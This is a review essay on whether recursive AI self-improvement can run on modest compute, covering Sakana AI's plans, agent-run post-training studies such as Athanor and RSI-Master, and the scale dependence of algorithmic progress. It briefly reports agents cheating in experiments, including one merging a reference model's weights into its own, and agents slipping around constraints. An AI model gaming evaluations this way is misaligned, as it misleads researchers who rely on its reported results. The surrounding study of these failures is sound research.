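The number of samples also doesn't measure the cost of testing each one. Checking a circle packing takes very little computation, whereas testing a new training method requires a training run. A nanochat run takes about two hours on eight GPUs to train a model that matches GPT-2. A search of 150 samples with runs of that size would take 2,400 GPU-hours and cost about $10,500 at the H100 price. If each run needed 1,000 times as much computation, the search would cost $10.5 million, though testing ideas on smaller models first would save part of that.

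### Sakana AI's claim about modest computing power

In June 2026 Sakana AI founded a laboratory for recursive self-improvement and said that such improvement is achievable on "modest, sample-efficient compute". It argues that countries and institutions without the largest data centres can compete if their systems learn more from each experiment.

"Modest" here refers to the resources of a country. Sakana AI writes of progress on "national, rather than hyperscale, compute budgets", and describes Japan's resources as large by global standards. If the company is right, dozens of countries might be able to run such a loop, but that would not show that someone with a few rented GPUs could.

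The company's roadmap has four phases. It will first build models designed from the start to act as agents, then have them carry out research from beginning to end. In the third phase, agents will write and test the code of the models they run on. In the fourth, the company will make the result widely available. The DGM does not fit exactly into any of these phases, because its agents rewrite the code around a model and not the model itself.

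Sakana AI offers its earlier research as evidence, including the DGM and ShinkaEvolve. It also cites ALE-Agent, which came first against 804 human participants in a contest to write optimization programs, at a computing cost that Sakana AI puts at $1,300. In its announcement, Sakana AI says the agent won by learning from its failures, "not by burning more inference", but elsewhere in the same announcement it describes the agent as using "massive inference-time scaling". Winning for $1,300 is impressive either way. It shows that an existing model can search efficiently for a good program, but not that anyone can train a better model cheaply.

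Two of the examples do concern training. In a 2024 project, a language model invented DiscoPOP, a method for training models on people's preferences between answers. ShinkaEvolve found a new loss function for spreading work among the parts of a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its weights for each token. Both results show that a search that uses little compute can find useful pieces of a training method. To complete a self-improvement loop, Sakana AI would have to use such discoveries to train a stronger model, have that model do the next search, and show that the gains continued.

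Outside reports of the launch made a similar point. The Decoder called the plan a plausible direction but "still a strategic bet" in *Sakana AI bets AI that improves itself can break the compute arms race*. In *AIs that program themselves*, Riethmüller also doubted that the plan would offset the advantage of the largest data centres.

Sakana AI (2026) has since published an account of a symposium where its researchers described their plans. Takuya Akiba, who leads its language-model team, agreed that using ever more GPUs is central to the competition. He described progress as computing power multiplied by research efficiency. He also cited an estimate by Epoch AI that final training runs took only about 10 percent of OpenAI's research and development computing. Much of the rest went to experiments.

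That estimate means the compute-light strategy could save a lot of computing, but it also limits the saving. Suppose a developer uses 10 units of computing for the final run and 90 for experiments. A search method that needs a tenth as many experiments cuts the total from 100 units to 19, a saving of about fivefold. Even if the experiments used no computing, the saving would be only tenfold, unless they also found a way to do the final run with less computing. A tenfold saving could matter a great deal to a national laboratory, but it would do little to close the 46,000-fold gap between a 32-GPU cluster and Colossus 2. Sakana AI also plans to publish its work openly, so larger developers could use the same methods.

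Robert Lange, who spoke for the self-improvement team, said that many automated research systems resemble "hyperparameter tuning on steroids". The company had already listed problems in its own loops in its announcement, such as edits that pass benchmarks but fail in use and agents that find ways around their constraints. Its researchers now plan to accept an improvement only if it recurs across several evaluations and holds up on tasks not used in the search.

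None of the laboratory's talks reported a model that had helped train a stronger successor. Sakana AI's first attempt will be Sawara, a series of language models it is building from scratch. It planned to start pre-training a small version in December 2026 and release the weights in spring 2027. Akiba expects Sawara to do some of the work on its own next version, a process he calls "fractional RSI" (recursive self-improvement). To test the company's claim, outsiders would need to know how much of that work Sawara did and how much computing each version took.

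## Agents that train small language models

Unlike the Darwin Gödel Machine, some newer systems have agents train a model's weights. In *Athanor*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave four agents based on Claude Opus 5.5 about four days to post-train Qwen3-4B-Base, a 4-billion-parameter model that its developer, Qwen, had only pre-trained.

### Four agents and 32 GPUs

The agents chose the training data, methods and settings, wrote their own programs and decided which version to submit. Their goal, given in a single sentence, was to raise the model's score as high as possible. They could read the web, but they could not call or download another model to learn from. Each agent had a server with eight data-centre GPUs.

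Athanor, the system the agents worked in, ran their jobs and kept every version of the model. It supplied 447 public datasets, with 40,113 rows removed because they overlapped with test questions. A program that the agents could not edit scored the model on six kinds of task. After the campaign, the researchers scored it again on a second set of tests that the agents did not know existed. The agents had starter code for common training methods, and running that code unchanged raised the score from 16.1 to 36.4.

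The agents started using each other's models only after a message from a human operator, who gave no research advice. After almost 16 hours, the operator told them that only the team's best model would count. One agent used a teammate's model 56 seconds later, and from hour 21 every new best score came from a model that combined several agents' training.

The campaign used 3,086 GPU-hours. Zhou and colleagues put the cost at about $10,800 for the GPUs, at $3.49 an hour, plus $1,074 for Opus 5.5. A small start-up could afford the total. The table compares the result with Qwen's own versions of the same model. Scores are averages out of 100.

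| Model | Visible tests | Hidden tests |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base, the starting point | 15.9 | 9.2 |
| The agents' model | 67.3 | 48.2 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | 66.5 | 47.9 |
| Qwen3-4B, which can reason before answering | 73.3 | 50.6 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507, which always does | 80.5 | 63.0 |

The agents' model matched Qwen's instruct version on average, and the hidden tests make it unlikely that this came from fitting the visible ones. Scores on individual tasks differed widely, however. On the hidden tests, the agents' model led by 74.7 to 66.8 at multi-step tasks in a text-based household game but trailed by 62.5 to 77.7 at logic puzzles. The two stronger Qwen versions are arguably the fairer comparison because, like the agents' model, they write out their reasoning before they answer.

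### Known methods and shared models

The winning model went through four stages. The score for each stage is the best that the model's ancestors reached on the visible tests at that stage, under the shorter answer limits used during the campaign.

1. **Fine-tuning (49.7).** Each agent trained the raw model on roughly 300,000 to 600,000 worked examples.
2. **Reinforcement learning (61.7).** The model tried each problem several times, a program checked the answers, and training made the better attempts more likely.
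3. **Merging (65.5).** The agents averaged the weights of one another's models.
4. **Self-distillation (66.1).** The model answered each problem four times. The agents kept the shortest correct answer, trained on those and averaged the resulting models.

None of these methods was new, but the agents made useful changes to them. One agent noticed that its model got stuck repeating itself when it always chose the most likely next token, as the test program required on most tasks. Reinforcement learning did not help at first because it trained the model on randomly sampled answers, which rarely got stuck. The agent then had the model generate a quarter of its training answers the way the test did, and the score rose from 49.7 to 57.3. Its teammates copied the change within hours.

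The agents also improved on a plain average by moving the merged model's weights further from the raw model's. They used W₀ + f·(W − W₀), where W₀ is the raw model's weights, W is the merged model's, and f is 1.2 or 1.3. This exaggerated everything the training had changed, which improved the model's logic but somewhat weakened its knowledge.

Progress slowed sharply. The first 34 points cost about $30 each, the next ten about $130 each and the last six about $1,300 each. Zhou and colleagues suggest this was partly because all four agents had picked the same main dataset within the first hour. Two later attempts with other data scored lower, and the agents dropped them. In the last two days, none of the steps that led to the winning model added new training data.

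### Twelve hours on one H100

*RSI-Master* (Du, Yang and colleagues, 2026) is closer to basement scale. It started from the same raw model but gave the agents one H100 for 12 hours, which costs about $53 at Runpod's price. The research agent was the open-weight Kimi K3. A main agent assigns research directions to workers, and separate reviewers check the workers' conclusions against the experimental records.

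The test was PostTrainBench, which covers seven skills with a separate run and final model for each. This is easier than Athanor's task of improving everything in one model.

| System, all using Kimi K3 | Average score |
|---|---|
| No post-training | 28.06 |
| Codex | 43.26 |
| Claude Code | 43.68 |
| Kimi Agent Swarm | 46.53 |
| RSI-Master | 54.49 |
| Qwen's own post-trained version | 66.47 |

RSI-Master closed 69 percent of the gap to Qwen's version. It scored 92.2 on school arithmetic, against 93.2 for Qwen's version, but only 23.3 against 50.0 on AIME, a mathematics competition for strong school students. It was still improving in the last six hours of the run, gaining 6.35 points on average.

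In one experiment, a human expert advised the main agent partway through the AIME run, and the score rose from 23.3 to 26.7 percent, or one more correct answer on a 30-question test. Du and colleagues treat this small gain as evidence that human guidance speeds up the research.

The plain agents also cheated. Du and colleagues found violations in 8.2 percent of Claude Code's experiments and 32.9 percent of Codex's, but none in those of RSI-Master, which restricted what its agents could do. In one case, Kimi Agent Swarm mixed 20 percent of Qwen's finished model into its own, which amounts to copying the human-made answer.

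Open-weight research agents have not always done this well. In April 2026, Kampa, Deuser and colleagues had agents train small models from scratch on one GPU without internet access (*1GC-7RC*, 2026). The leading proprietary models did better than Kimi K2.5 and K2.6, two predecessors of Kimi K3.

### Data as a borrowed input

A small group can get training data in three ways. It can download published text and problems. It can have its own model produce examples and check them with a program. Or it can use distillation, which means training one model, the student, on the answers of a stronger one, the teacher. Distillation works well because the student trains on complete solutions to problems it could not have solved itself.

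Athanor's agents could not call a teacher model, but they still relied on distillation. Between 76 and 87 percent of the public data in their first mixtures came from AM-Thinking-v1-Distilled, a free reasoning dataset that its publishers generated with a stronger model. The fine-tuning stage that used this dataset accounts for about two thirds of the total gain. Qwen also used distillation to build its small models, but from its own larger models.

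The small group starts from a model that a developer has already pre-trained, which could have taken roughly 80 times as many GPU-hours as the whole Athanor campaign. Pre-training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token. Suppose the model has 4 billion parameters and was pre-trained on 15 trillion tokens. That takes 3.6 × 10²³ operations, or about 250,000 hours on an H100 that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second.

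Someone who downloads fine-tuning data written by a teacher model also benefits from the computation used to train the teacher and generate the data. The largest fine-tuning mixture behind the winning model had 602,000 rows of at most 16,384 tokens each, or fewer than 10 billion tokens in all. If the teacher's developer also trained it on 15 trillion tokens, that training took at least 4,500 times as many operations as generating those rows, regardless of the teacher's size.

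RSI-Master's agents could also call stronger models directly, including DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GLM-5.2, at up to 2 million tokens a minute. That limit allows up to 1.4 billion tokens over 12 hours, so the agents had access to far more computing than the single H100. *RSIGym* (2026) also let agents generate training data with frontier models. It gave Claude Opus 5 $500 of services per benchmark to improve a model and its scaffold together. Claude Opus 5 raised the score on SWE-bench Verified from 17.7 to 50.3 percent, although its agents had seen the test tasks during development.

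Schröder (2026), in *The Frontier Must Grow*, tested a loop with no teacher. Qwen3-4B wrote short programs in the language Lua and predicted what each would print. An interpreter then ran each program to get the correct output. If the model got a program's output wrong at least once in four tries, the loop added that program to a growing training set. After each round, the loop trained a fresh copy of the original model on the whole set, and the improved copy wrote the next programs.

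Over three rounds, accuracy on a new exam rose from 8.3 percent to 8.7, then 13.8 and 16.7. Each of the four repetitions took about three hours on one data-centre chip, so the loop could run in a basement. But it improved only one narrow skill, answering without reasoning first. When Schröder let the original model reason, it scored at least 47.3 percent with no further training.

The interpreter was essential because it gave the right answer even to problems the model never solved. Athanor's self-distillation had no such source, so it could keep only answers the model had got right. The model rarely solved the larger logic puzzles, which left it little to learn from on the tasks where it was weakest. A teacher removes that limit, as does an automatic checker that can produce answers as well as test them. For many research decisions, neither exists outside a frontier lab, and they may not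 exist inside one either.

### Whether the trained model could take over

To close Athanor's loop, the 4-billion-parameter model would have to do Opus 5.5's job in the next campaign. That job took thousands of model calls over four days and included diagnosing faults, such as the repeated answers, and writing training programs. Only 41 of the agents' 2,611 commands to Athanor failed.

The trained model solved 51 percent of programming-contest problems from 2024 and 38 percent of those from 2025. Each problem requires a short, self-contained program and has a clear answer, so solving one is much easier than running a research project. Zhou and colleagues did not test the model as a research agent, but results from larger models suggest it would fail. Qwen3.8-27B, a newer model with almost seven times as many parameters, completed only 12.4 percent of the practical computing tasks in Terminal-Bench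 2.1 with a minimal scaffold, even with three tries at each.

That larger model, Qwen3.8-27B, has nevertheless modified itself in a closed loop. In *RSI-Env* (Qu, Fan and colleagues, 2026), it changed both its scaffold and its weights over ten rounds of up to three hours each, on a cluster with 64 GPUs. Each accepted version carried out the next round, but the system accepted any version that ran, whether or not it was better.

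In the most successful run, the model had to improve its use of knowledge. It first edited its scaffold, and its score on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, rose from 82 to 85 percent. The edited version then wrote 48 training examples and retrained its weights on them, and the score rose to 88 percent. The two gains are equal, so they show neither acceleration nor slowing, and each is less than twice the standard error of a single score on the 500-question test.

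The same run made the model worse at work that research depends on. It completed 5 of 89 Terminal-Bench tasks, down from 11, and its score on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, fell from 65 to 53 percent. In the growth law, A rose on one test while S, the quality of the research effort, probably fell.

Qu and colleagues also had GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra try to improve Qwen, with their own weights and scaffolds fixed. On the knowledge task, Sol raised Qwen's SimpleQA score to 86.6 percent and Astra left it at 82. Surprisingly, neither was consistently better than Qwen at improving Qwen. But Sol stopped after little more than an hour and Astra after four to seven hours, while Qwen used 25 to 29, and neither Sol nor Astra retrained Qwen's weights. The comparison also lacks a run in which the original Qwen made every change, so nobody can tell how much was gained by having the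 improved Qwen make later changes.

### Results over several generations

A few other experiments retrained a model repeatedly, using each updated version to produce material for the next round. In *Recursive Self-Editing* (2026), Qwen3.8-27B wrote changes to its own weights, and the system kept a change only if the edited model beat the previous version on hidden questions. *Recursive Self-Improvement via On-Policy Distillation for Reasoning* (2026) used Qwen3-14B as its own teacher. *Third Eye* (Dutta, Padala and colleagues, 2026) tested whether updates to models with 3 to 8 billion parameters were still useful after the models updated themselves again.

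| Experiment | Model size | Change at each stage, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Qu and colleagues, knowledge run | 27 billion | +3.0, +3.0 |
| *Recursive Self-Editing* | 27 billion | +1.2, +0.5, +0.1, +0.7 |
| Schröder | 4 billion | +0.4, +5.0, +2.9 |
| *On-Policy Distillation*, at steps 10, 20, 30 and 50 | 14 billion | +4.5, +16.7, +23.8, −1.2 |
| Dutta and colleagues, effect of a further update | 3 and 4 billion | −1.8 |

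The on-policy distillation run looks like a small foom for 30 steps, but the average answer also grew from about 3,500 tokens to 15,900. The training probably taught the model to reason at length when its separate reasoning mode was off. After those 30 steps the gain stopped, although the answers kept getting longer. People designed the training procedure, and the model supplied only the practice material.

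Schröder's gains rose and then fell, even though each round added twice as many programs as the one before. The second round gained 0.83 points per 100 new programs, and the third gained 0.24. When the original model wrote all 2,100 programs and a fresh copy trained on them all at once, accuracy reached 14.6 percent. The three rounds scored 2.1 points higher, but the confidence interval for that difference runs from −0.2 to 4.6 points. Most of the improvement therefore came from more checked data, and it is unclear whether using improved models to write the programs helped at all.

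In *Recursive Self-Editing*, the four accepted changes added 2.5 points on the questions used to select them but only 1.45 on a separate test, so some of the 2.5-point gain was probably luck in the selection. The results in *Third Eye* are stronger evidence against the scenario. In its main comparison, the best first update had almost no effect on average, and a further update lowered performance by 1.8 points (interval 0.7 to 2.9).

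None of these runs is long enough to estimate r. The survey *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) lists another case in which an updated 27-billion-parameter model took over as the improver, but that run lasted only two cycles. So far, retraining has produced gains for a few rounds, but the gains have not kept growing.

### Sol, Luna and Clark's forecast

OpenAI said that GPT-5.6 Sol had post-trained Luna, the smallest model in the same family. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*, a researcher gave Sol a short prompt, and Sol then found the training settings, chose the GPUs, started the job and checked that it was running properly. An OpenAI employee later said that most of the settings already existed from Sol's own post-training, and that Sol had adapted them for the smaller model, a task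 that might have taken two researchers an extra two weeks.

That saving is useful, but it came from one engineering task within a process that people had designed, on OpenAI's hardware. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) places Sol below the company's High threshold for AI self-improvement and reports METR's judgement that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research.

Luna itself is a stronger candidate for taking over research than Athanor's model. It ranked below Sol but above GPT-5.5, an earlier and larger release, on OpenAI's internal test of AI research tasks, so a small model can be better at research than the previous generation's large one. But Luna began with OpenAI's pre-training, so it does not show that a small group could build such a model.

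Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, predicted in *Automating AI Research* (2026) that a model would train its successor from start to finish within a year or two. He was confident of at least a proof of concept with a non-frontier model. He also saw at least a 60 percent chance that AI research would run with no human involvement by the end of 2028. He thought most AI progress comes from scaling up systems and fixing what breaks, which needs few radical ideas. When he wrote in May, the best agents scored 25 to 28 percent on PostTrainBench, compared with 51 percent for human-made models. The results from RSI-Master and Athanor fit his expectation of rapid progress, though they can't be compared directly with those figures.

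Whether the forecast has already come true depends on what counts as a successor. In RSI-Env, a non-frontier model retrained itself on 48 examples, and the retrained model ran the next round. If training a successor from start to finish includes pre-training, it takes far more compute. Under the assumptions above, a single H100 would need about 28 years to pre-train even a 4-billion-parameter model.

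## How much past progress was available to small computers

A loop on a few machines cannot add chips, so its gains have to come from better methods. Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated that new methods made training language models about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. If that whole gain had been available on small computers, fixed hardware would be a much weaker objection to the basement scenario. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) examines where the gain came from and concludes that most of it appears only in large training runs.

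### What small experiments can account for

Gundlach and colleagues took a modern transformer with 3.6 million parameters and swapped its parts for older ones, one at a time. After each swap, they measured how much more computation the model needed to reach the same loss. Most swaps made little difference. The model needed 44 percent more computation with an older way of marking each token's position in the text, and less than 5 percent more with an older learning-rate schedule.

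They also compared the modern transformer with an LSTM, a type of network that was standard in language modelling before the transformer appeared in 2017. The transformer needed 7.9 times less computation, and that figure already includes the smaller improvements. They took three more factors from other research: about 2 for mixture-of-experts models, 3 for better datasets and 1.6 for better tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens. These four factors multiply to about 76, which leaves a factor of 290 unexplained.

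Even 76 may be too high, because several changes together can yield less than the product of their separate gains. The individual gains between the LSTM and the modern transformer multiply to 21.7, but the measured gain from all of them together was 7.9. This is probably because the parts of a model suit one another, so an old part does more harm in a modern model than among other old parts. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. Karpathy's loop avoids this overestimate because it tests each change on top of the ones it has kept, but multiplying gains from separate agents or papers will overstate the total.

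### How the gain depends on scale

The compute-equivalent gain of a new method is how many times less computation it needs to match an old method's result. Earlier estimates mostly treated this gain as a single number, but Gundlach and colleagues define it as a function, f, whose value may change as the old method's computation, C, grows. If the old method reaches some loss with computation C, the new method reaches the same loss with C/f(C).

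For the step from the LSTM to the modern transformer, it does change. The gain is 7.9 at a loss that a transformer reaches with about 10¹⁵ operations. At a stricter loss it is 29, and at the computing levels of 2017 it would be about 77. To see why, Gundlach and colleagues trained both designs at many sizes and fitted the results to the curve

L − 1.9 = a · C^(−α)

Here L is the loss, a is a constant, and 1.9 is the estimated loss that no model can avoid, since text is partly unpredictable. The exponent α measures how fast the rest of the loss falls as computation grows. It was 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the transformer, so ten times as much computation removes 14 percent of the LSTM's avoidable loss and 19 percent of the transformer's.

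Each time the LSTM's computation grows tenfold, the transformer's therefore needs to grow only by a factor of 10^(0.067/0.093), or about 5.3, to match it. The transformer's advantage grows by a factor of about 1.9 each time, which makes f(C) proportional to C^0.28. If the two exponents were equal, the advantage would be the same at every scale. This was roughly true of the smaller improvements, since a transformer with four of its parts changed back to older versions had an exponent of 0.089, close to the modern one's 0.093.

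One other change depended strongly on scale: the Chinchilla rule replaced the Kaplan rule of 2020 in 2022. Both are rules for dividing a training budget between a larger model and more text. With ten times the budget, a developer following the Kaplan rule would train a model about 5.4 times as large. Under the Chinchilla rule, the model would be only about 2.8 times as large, leaving more of the budget for text.

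The table shows the gains at 1.3 × 10²² operations, which Gundlach and colleagues take as the typical amount of compute for a notable model in 2023. The last column gives each change's share on a log scale, where every doubling counts equally.

| Change | Gain | Share on a log scale |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352 | 72% |
| Kaplan rule to Chinchilla rule | 3.7 | 16% |
| Improvements that do not depend on scale | 2.6 | 12% |
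| All together | about 3,360 | 100% |

The two scale-dependent changes make up 88 percent of the total. A factor of 6.5 is unexplained and may come from better data, many small innovations or errors in the estimate.

Those errors could be large. The biggest transformer in the scaling experiments had only 29 million parameters, and the final experiments took three days on eight V100s, an older data-centre GPU. Anson Ho, who led the work behind the 22,000-fold estimate, objects in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* that the results depend on extrapolating a trend across about five orders of magnitude. When Gundlach and colleagues made the difference between the two exponents 25 percent smaller or larger, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. They also had little earlier research on scaling LSTMs to guide them, so a better-tuned LSTM might perform better at large scale.

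The scale-dependent changes dominated in all of these variations, so that conclusion is firmer than the figure of 3,360. It may even understate how much of the progress depended on scale. Gundlach and colleagues count mixture-of-experts models as a constant factor of 2, but Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two studies in which the gain grows with scale. The gain is a factor of 7 at 10²² operations in one study and 20 at 10²⁰ in the other.

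### Smaller gains from known advances

A small loop gains less from methods that are already widely known. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the total gain from better algorithms is perhaps 20-fold at 10¹⁶ operations, which an H100 can perform in about 25 seconds. By comparison, ten years of Moore's law would make hardware 32 times more efficient.

Forethought did a similar calculation with figures from an earlier version of the paper. Between 2017 and 2025, efficiency rose 21,400-fold for developers whose training runs kept growing, doubling about every 7 months. For a developer whose runs stayed at 10¹⁸ operations, it rose only 155-fold, doubling about every 13 months, and nearly all of that gain came from the switch to transformers.

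This matters for r, the returns to research, which Cunningham and colleagues put near 1 based on the growth of training efficiency. If efficiency at a fixed scale doubles every 13 months instead of every 7, r drops to about 0.5, too low for a closed loop to speed up. Ho also argues that existing estimates count progress from larger training runs as the work of researchers. But he thinks software has improved faster than most estimates assume, by about tenfold a year, with a plausible range from 2 to 50, which would raise r. He now considers a self-sustaining acceleration from software alone less likely than he did, though still possible.

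What counts as a small computer also changes. A cluster of 32 H100s could do 1.3 × 10²² operations in about 12 days, so a start-up can now afford one training run at the scale where the estimated gain is 3,360, but not the hundreds that a loop needs. A five-minute run on one H100, as in Karpathy's autoresearch, uses about 10¹⁷ operations. The start-up can therefore use an advance that helps at 10²² operations, but its loop searches at a scale where that advance may have little measurable effect.

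According to Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, export controls restricted the Chinese developer DeepSeek's access to the best chips, and it trained DeepSeek-V3 with 2.8 million GPU-hours, compared with 30.8 million for Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model. But DeepSeek's most useful innovations work best at scale, and 32 GPUs would take about ten years to provide even 2.8 million GPU-hours.

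### Failing to recognise an important advance

A small loop can also find a major improvement and discard it because the gain is tiny at small scale. By the formula that Gundlach and colleagues derive, switching from the Kaplan rule to the Chinchilla rule saves about 1 percent of the compute in a training run of 10¹⁹ operations, which takes seven hours on one H100. Random variation between training runs could easily hide a gain that small. At 1.3 × 10²² operations, the same switch reduces the compute needed by a factor of 3.7. Gundlach and colleagues add that some methods might harm small models and still help large ones.

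Ho's two examples are training on human feedback and training models to reason, which would probably have been a waste of time with a model as small as GPT-2 but became very important in larger ones. Conversely, Alex Paino, who helped pre-train GPT-4.5 at OpenAI, has said that many ideas look good at small scale and then fail at large scale.

A careful group can guard against some of these errors by measuring slopes. Gundlach and colleagues found the transformer's steeper curve on eight old GPUs by training both designs at many sizes. A loop that tests every idea at a single size, as Karpathy's does, cannot detect a difference in slope.

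However, slopes are hard to measure well. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reports that small models are unusually difficult to tune, so a researcher may have to try hundreds of configurations before a clear trend appears. Small errors in the trend grow when the researcher extends it to larger models. Because each idea would take many runs, a loop on one GPU would test far fewer ideas in a night.

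### Progress that small computers did share in

The analysis by Gundlach and colleagues covers pre-training and relies on other people's estimates for data. Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, sorts progress more broadly, into five kinds:

- **The learning algorithm itself.** Apart from the transformer and its proper settings, Byrnes thinks this has improved less than tenfold since 2018.
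- **Methods for handling long texts.** He considers these very important but does not put a number on them.
- **Fitting the software to the hardware.** This can save a lot at first, but no chip can run at more than full capacity.
- **Better data.** This includes examples written by experts and examples generated by stronger models.
- **Changes that are hard to express as efficiency.** Examples are training on human feedback and long reasoning before an answer.

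Byrnes checks this account against Karpathy's nanochat. OpenAI's training run for GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019, while Karpathy matched the model seven years later for $73, about 600 times less. Byrnes guesses that cheaper hardware accounts for a factor of 6, better learning algorithms for 5, software tuning for 2.5 and better data for 8. By those guesses, the improvements other than hardware made training about 100 times cheaper, halving the cost every 13 months. Anyone can now train this model in an afternoon, so small computers have benefited from a good deal of progress, most of all from better data.

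*Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) supports the emphasis on data. It describes an experiment that trained small models on each combination of publicly known training methods and public datasets from different years. With 10¹⁹ operations, moving from 2019 data to 2025 data gave a 12-fold gain, and moving from the old methods to the new ones gave a 3.7-fold gain. Multiplying these would give a 44-fold gain, but the reported combined gain of 1.57-fold a year comes to only about 15-fold over six years.

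An unattended loop is well suited to testing training data, since an agent can filter the text in a new way, train a small model and compare scores. But Patel and Han warn that the benefit of better data may shrink in larger models. A small model has limited capacity, so the quality of its training text matters a lot, while a large one can still learn from poorer text. Most of the datasets were also different selections from the same collection of web pages, and there is a limit to how much better selection can help.

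Post-training might add more. Byrnes leaves it out of his efficiency figures, but a commenter on *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress* argued that he should include it, because a small model with good post-training can match a much larger one without it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, includes post-training in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) and gets a much higher rate. It estimates that from 2023 to 2025, the computation needed to catch up with a given level of ability fell by a factor of 16 to 60 each year.

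Catching up is easier than leading, though, because a follower can use distillation. Ho cites DistilBERT, a small model that kept 97 percent of its teacher's abilities with 3 percent of the training computation, not counting the teacher's own. But a foom has to go far past the frontier, where there is no stronger model to distill.

In a different reply, Cunningham and colleagues argue that the record may reflect what researchers were looking for. Computing power was growing quickly, so developers had little reason to seek methods that get the most out of a small machine rather than ones that work best in large runs. A loop on fixed hardware might find methods they overlooked. This is possible, but plenty of people have tried to get more out of small machines, including everyone in the nanoGPT speedrun, and Byrnes estimates that learning algorithms have still improved less than tenfold since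 2018. He expects a future algorithm of a different kind, which this record would not constrain.

### Whether agents' small finds carry over to larger models

In Karpathy's test, changes found on a 12-layer model cut the training time of a 24-layer one by 11 percent. *Agentic Discovery of Neural Architectures* (Pepe, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested a much larger jump. Eleven agents had 24 hours to combine basic components into new designs, which they tested in models with millions of parameters. The researchers then enlarged the best designs to 350 million, 1 billion and 3 billion parameters. At 1 billion, these designs consistently beat that of Llama 3.2, an open-weight model from Meta, and two of them raised accuracy by 2.4 and 3.8 percent. The gains are modest, but they show that designs agents find using tiny models can still help in much larger ones.

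Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovered, Not Designed*, compared searches that first tested ideas on small samples of the training data with searches that used all the data every time. In both, GPT-5.5 proposed changes to the training of a language model with 185 million parameters. The small-sample searches tested each idea on 2 or 5 percent of the data. Ideas that worked had to pass on other small samples, and then on two samples of about 10 percent, before the researchers tried them on all the data. Both approaches had the same total GPU time, so each small-sample search could run for 100 rounds and each full-data search for only 14.

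In the searches that tried ideas in small tests first, 13 of the 39 ideas that reached full training raised accuracy by at least 1 percent, and the best gain was 2.48 percent. In the other searches, none of 70 ideas reached 1 percent, and the best gain was 0.92 percent. Each comparison took thousands of GPU-hours, which a small start-up could afford. This is good evidence that small tests can guide larger runs. However, two thirds of the ideas that had passed every smaller test missed the 1 percent target at full scale, and the full-scale runs used more data but the same size of model.

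Results were worse when the model was also larger. Peng and colleagues also had agents search for better reinforcement-learning methods on models with 1.5 billion parameters, then tried the 12 most promising on a 3-billion-parameter model. Only 2 passed. On a separate set of coding problems, the best one solved 23.10 percent, slightly less than the original method's 23.26 percent.

An unattended agent may not check whether settings that worked on a small model still work on a larger one. In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026), an agent tuned an image classifier with 5.8 million parameters and then one with 22 million. On the first model, it found that removing mixup, a technique that blends pairs of training images, raised accuracy by 0.68 percentage points. On the second, adding mixup raised accuracy by 0.77 points. The second task also had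 100 kinds of image instead of 10, so model size may not be the cause. Either way, the agent carried its old settings over without comment and retested them only after a person prompted it.

Agents have also been poor at deciding how large their experiments should be. In one test from *MLS-Bench* (2026), five agents had a fixed amount of computation to divide among training runs of different sizes. Only GPT-5.4 did better with this freedom than without it, and Claude Opus 4.6 used a lot of computation and did worse. Those models are now several releases old, and TasteVal found that newer ones choose experiments better.

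In a more recent test, *SLDBench v2* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2026), agents bought experimental results and used them to predict how larger models would perform. The agents preferred cheap experiments and spent on average between 8 and 44 percent of what all the results would have cost. Their predictions were sometimes good, but the cheap results often left out the conditions they needed to extrapolate, a problem that better models may not remove. These agents could have bought the expensive results, but a loop on one GPU could not produce them.

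## Whether more AI researchers can replace more computing power

When a closed loop reduces the computing power its agents need, it gains AI labour but no extra chips for experiments. The growth law leaves this out. Critics of the idea that software alone could drive rapid AI improvement argue that extra AI researchers on a fixed set of chips would eventually be left waiting to run experiments. Since ideas get harder to find, each new one would also take more experiments than the last, so progress would slow even if the agents planned every experiment perfectly. This compute-bottleneck argument applies to a large data centre as well as to a basement.

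### The elasticity of substitution

How strong the bottleneck is depends on how well thinking can make up for missing experiments. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. Let K be the computing power available for experiments, L the amount of research labour and F the research output they produce together. With equal weights on the two inputs,

F = (½·K^ρ + ½·L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

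Suppose K and L both start at 1, so F is also 1, and L then rises to 100 while K stays fixed. If σ is 0.5, ρ is −1 and F rises to 1/(0.5 + 0.005), or about 2. If σ is 2, ρ is 0.5 and F rises to (0.5 + 5)², or about 30.

| σ | Output with 100 times the labour | With a million times | With unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 3.7 | 5.0 | 5 |
| 0.83 | 6.0 | 24 | 32 |
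| 1 | 10 | 1,000 | no limit |
| 2 | 30 | 250,000 | no limit |

At σ = 0, labour and experiments are like left and right shoes, and more of one is useless without more of the other. Economists call inputs complements when σ is below 1 and substitutes when it is above 1. If labour and experiments are complements, adding labour alone can raise output only up to a ceiling, which is 2^(σ/(1 − σ)) times its starting level when the two inputs have equal weights.

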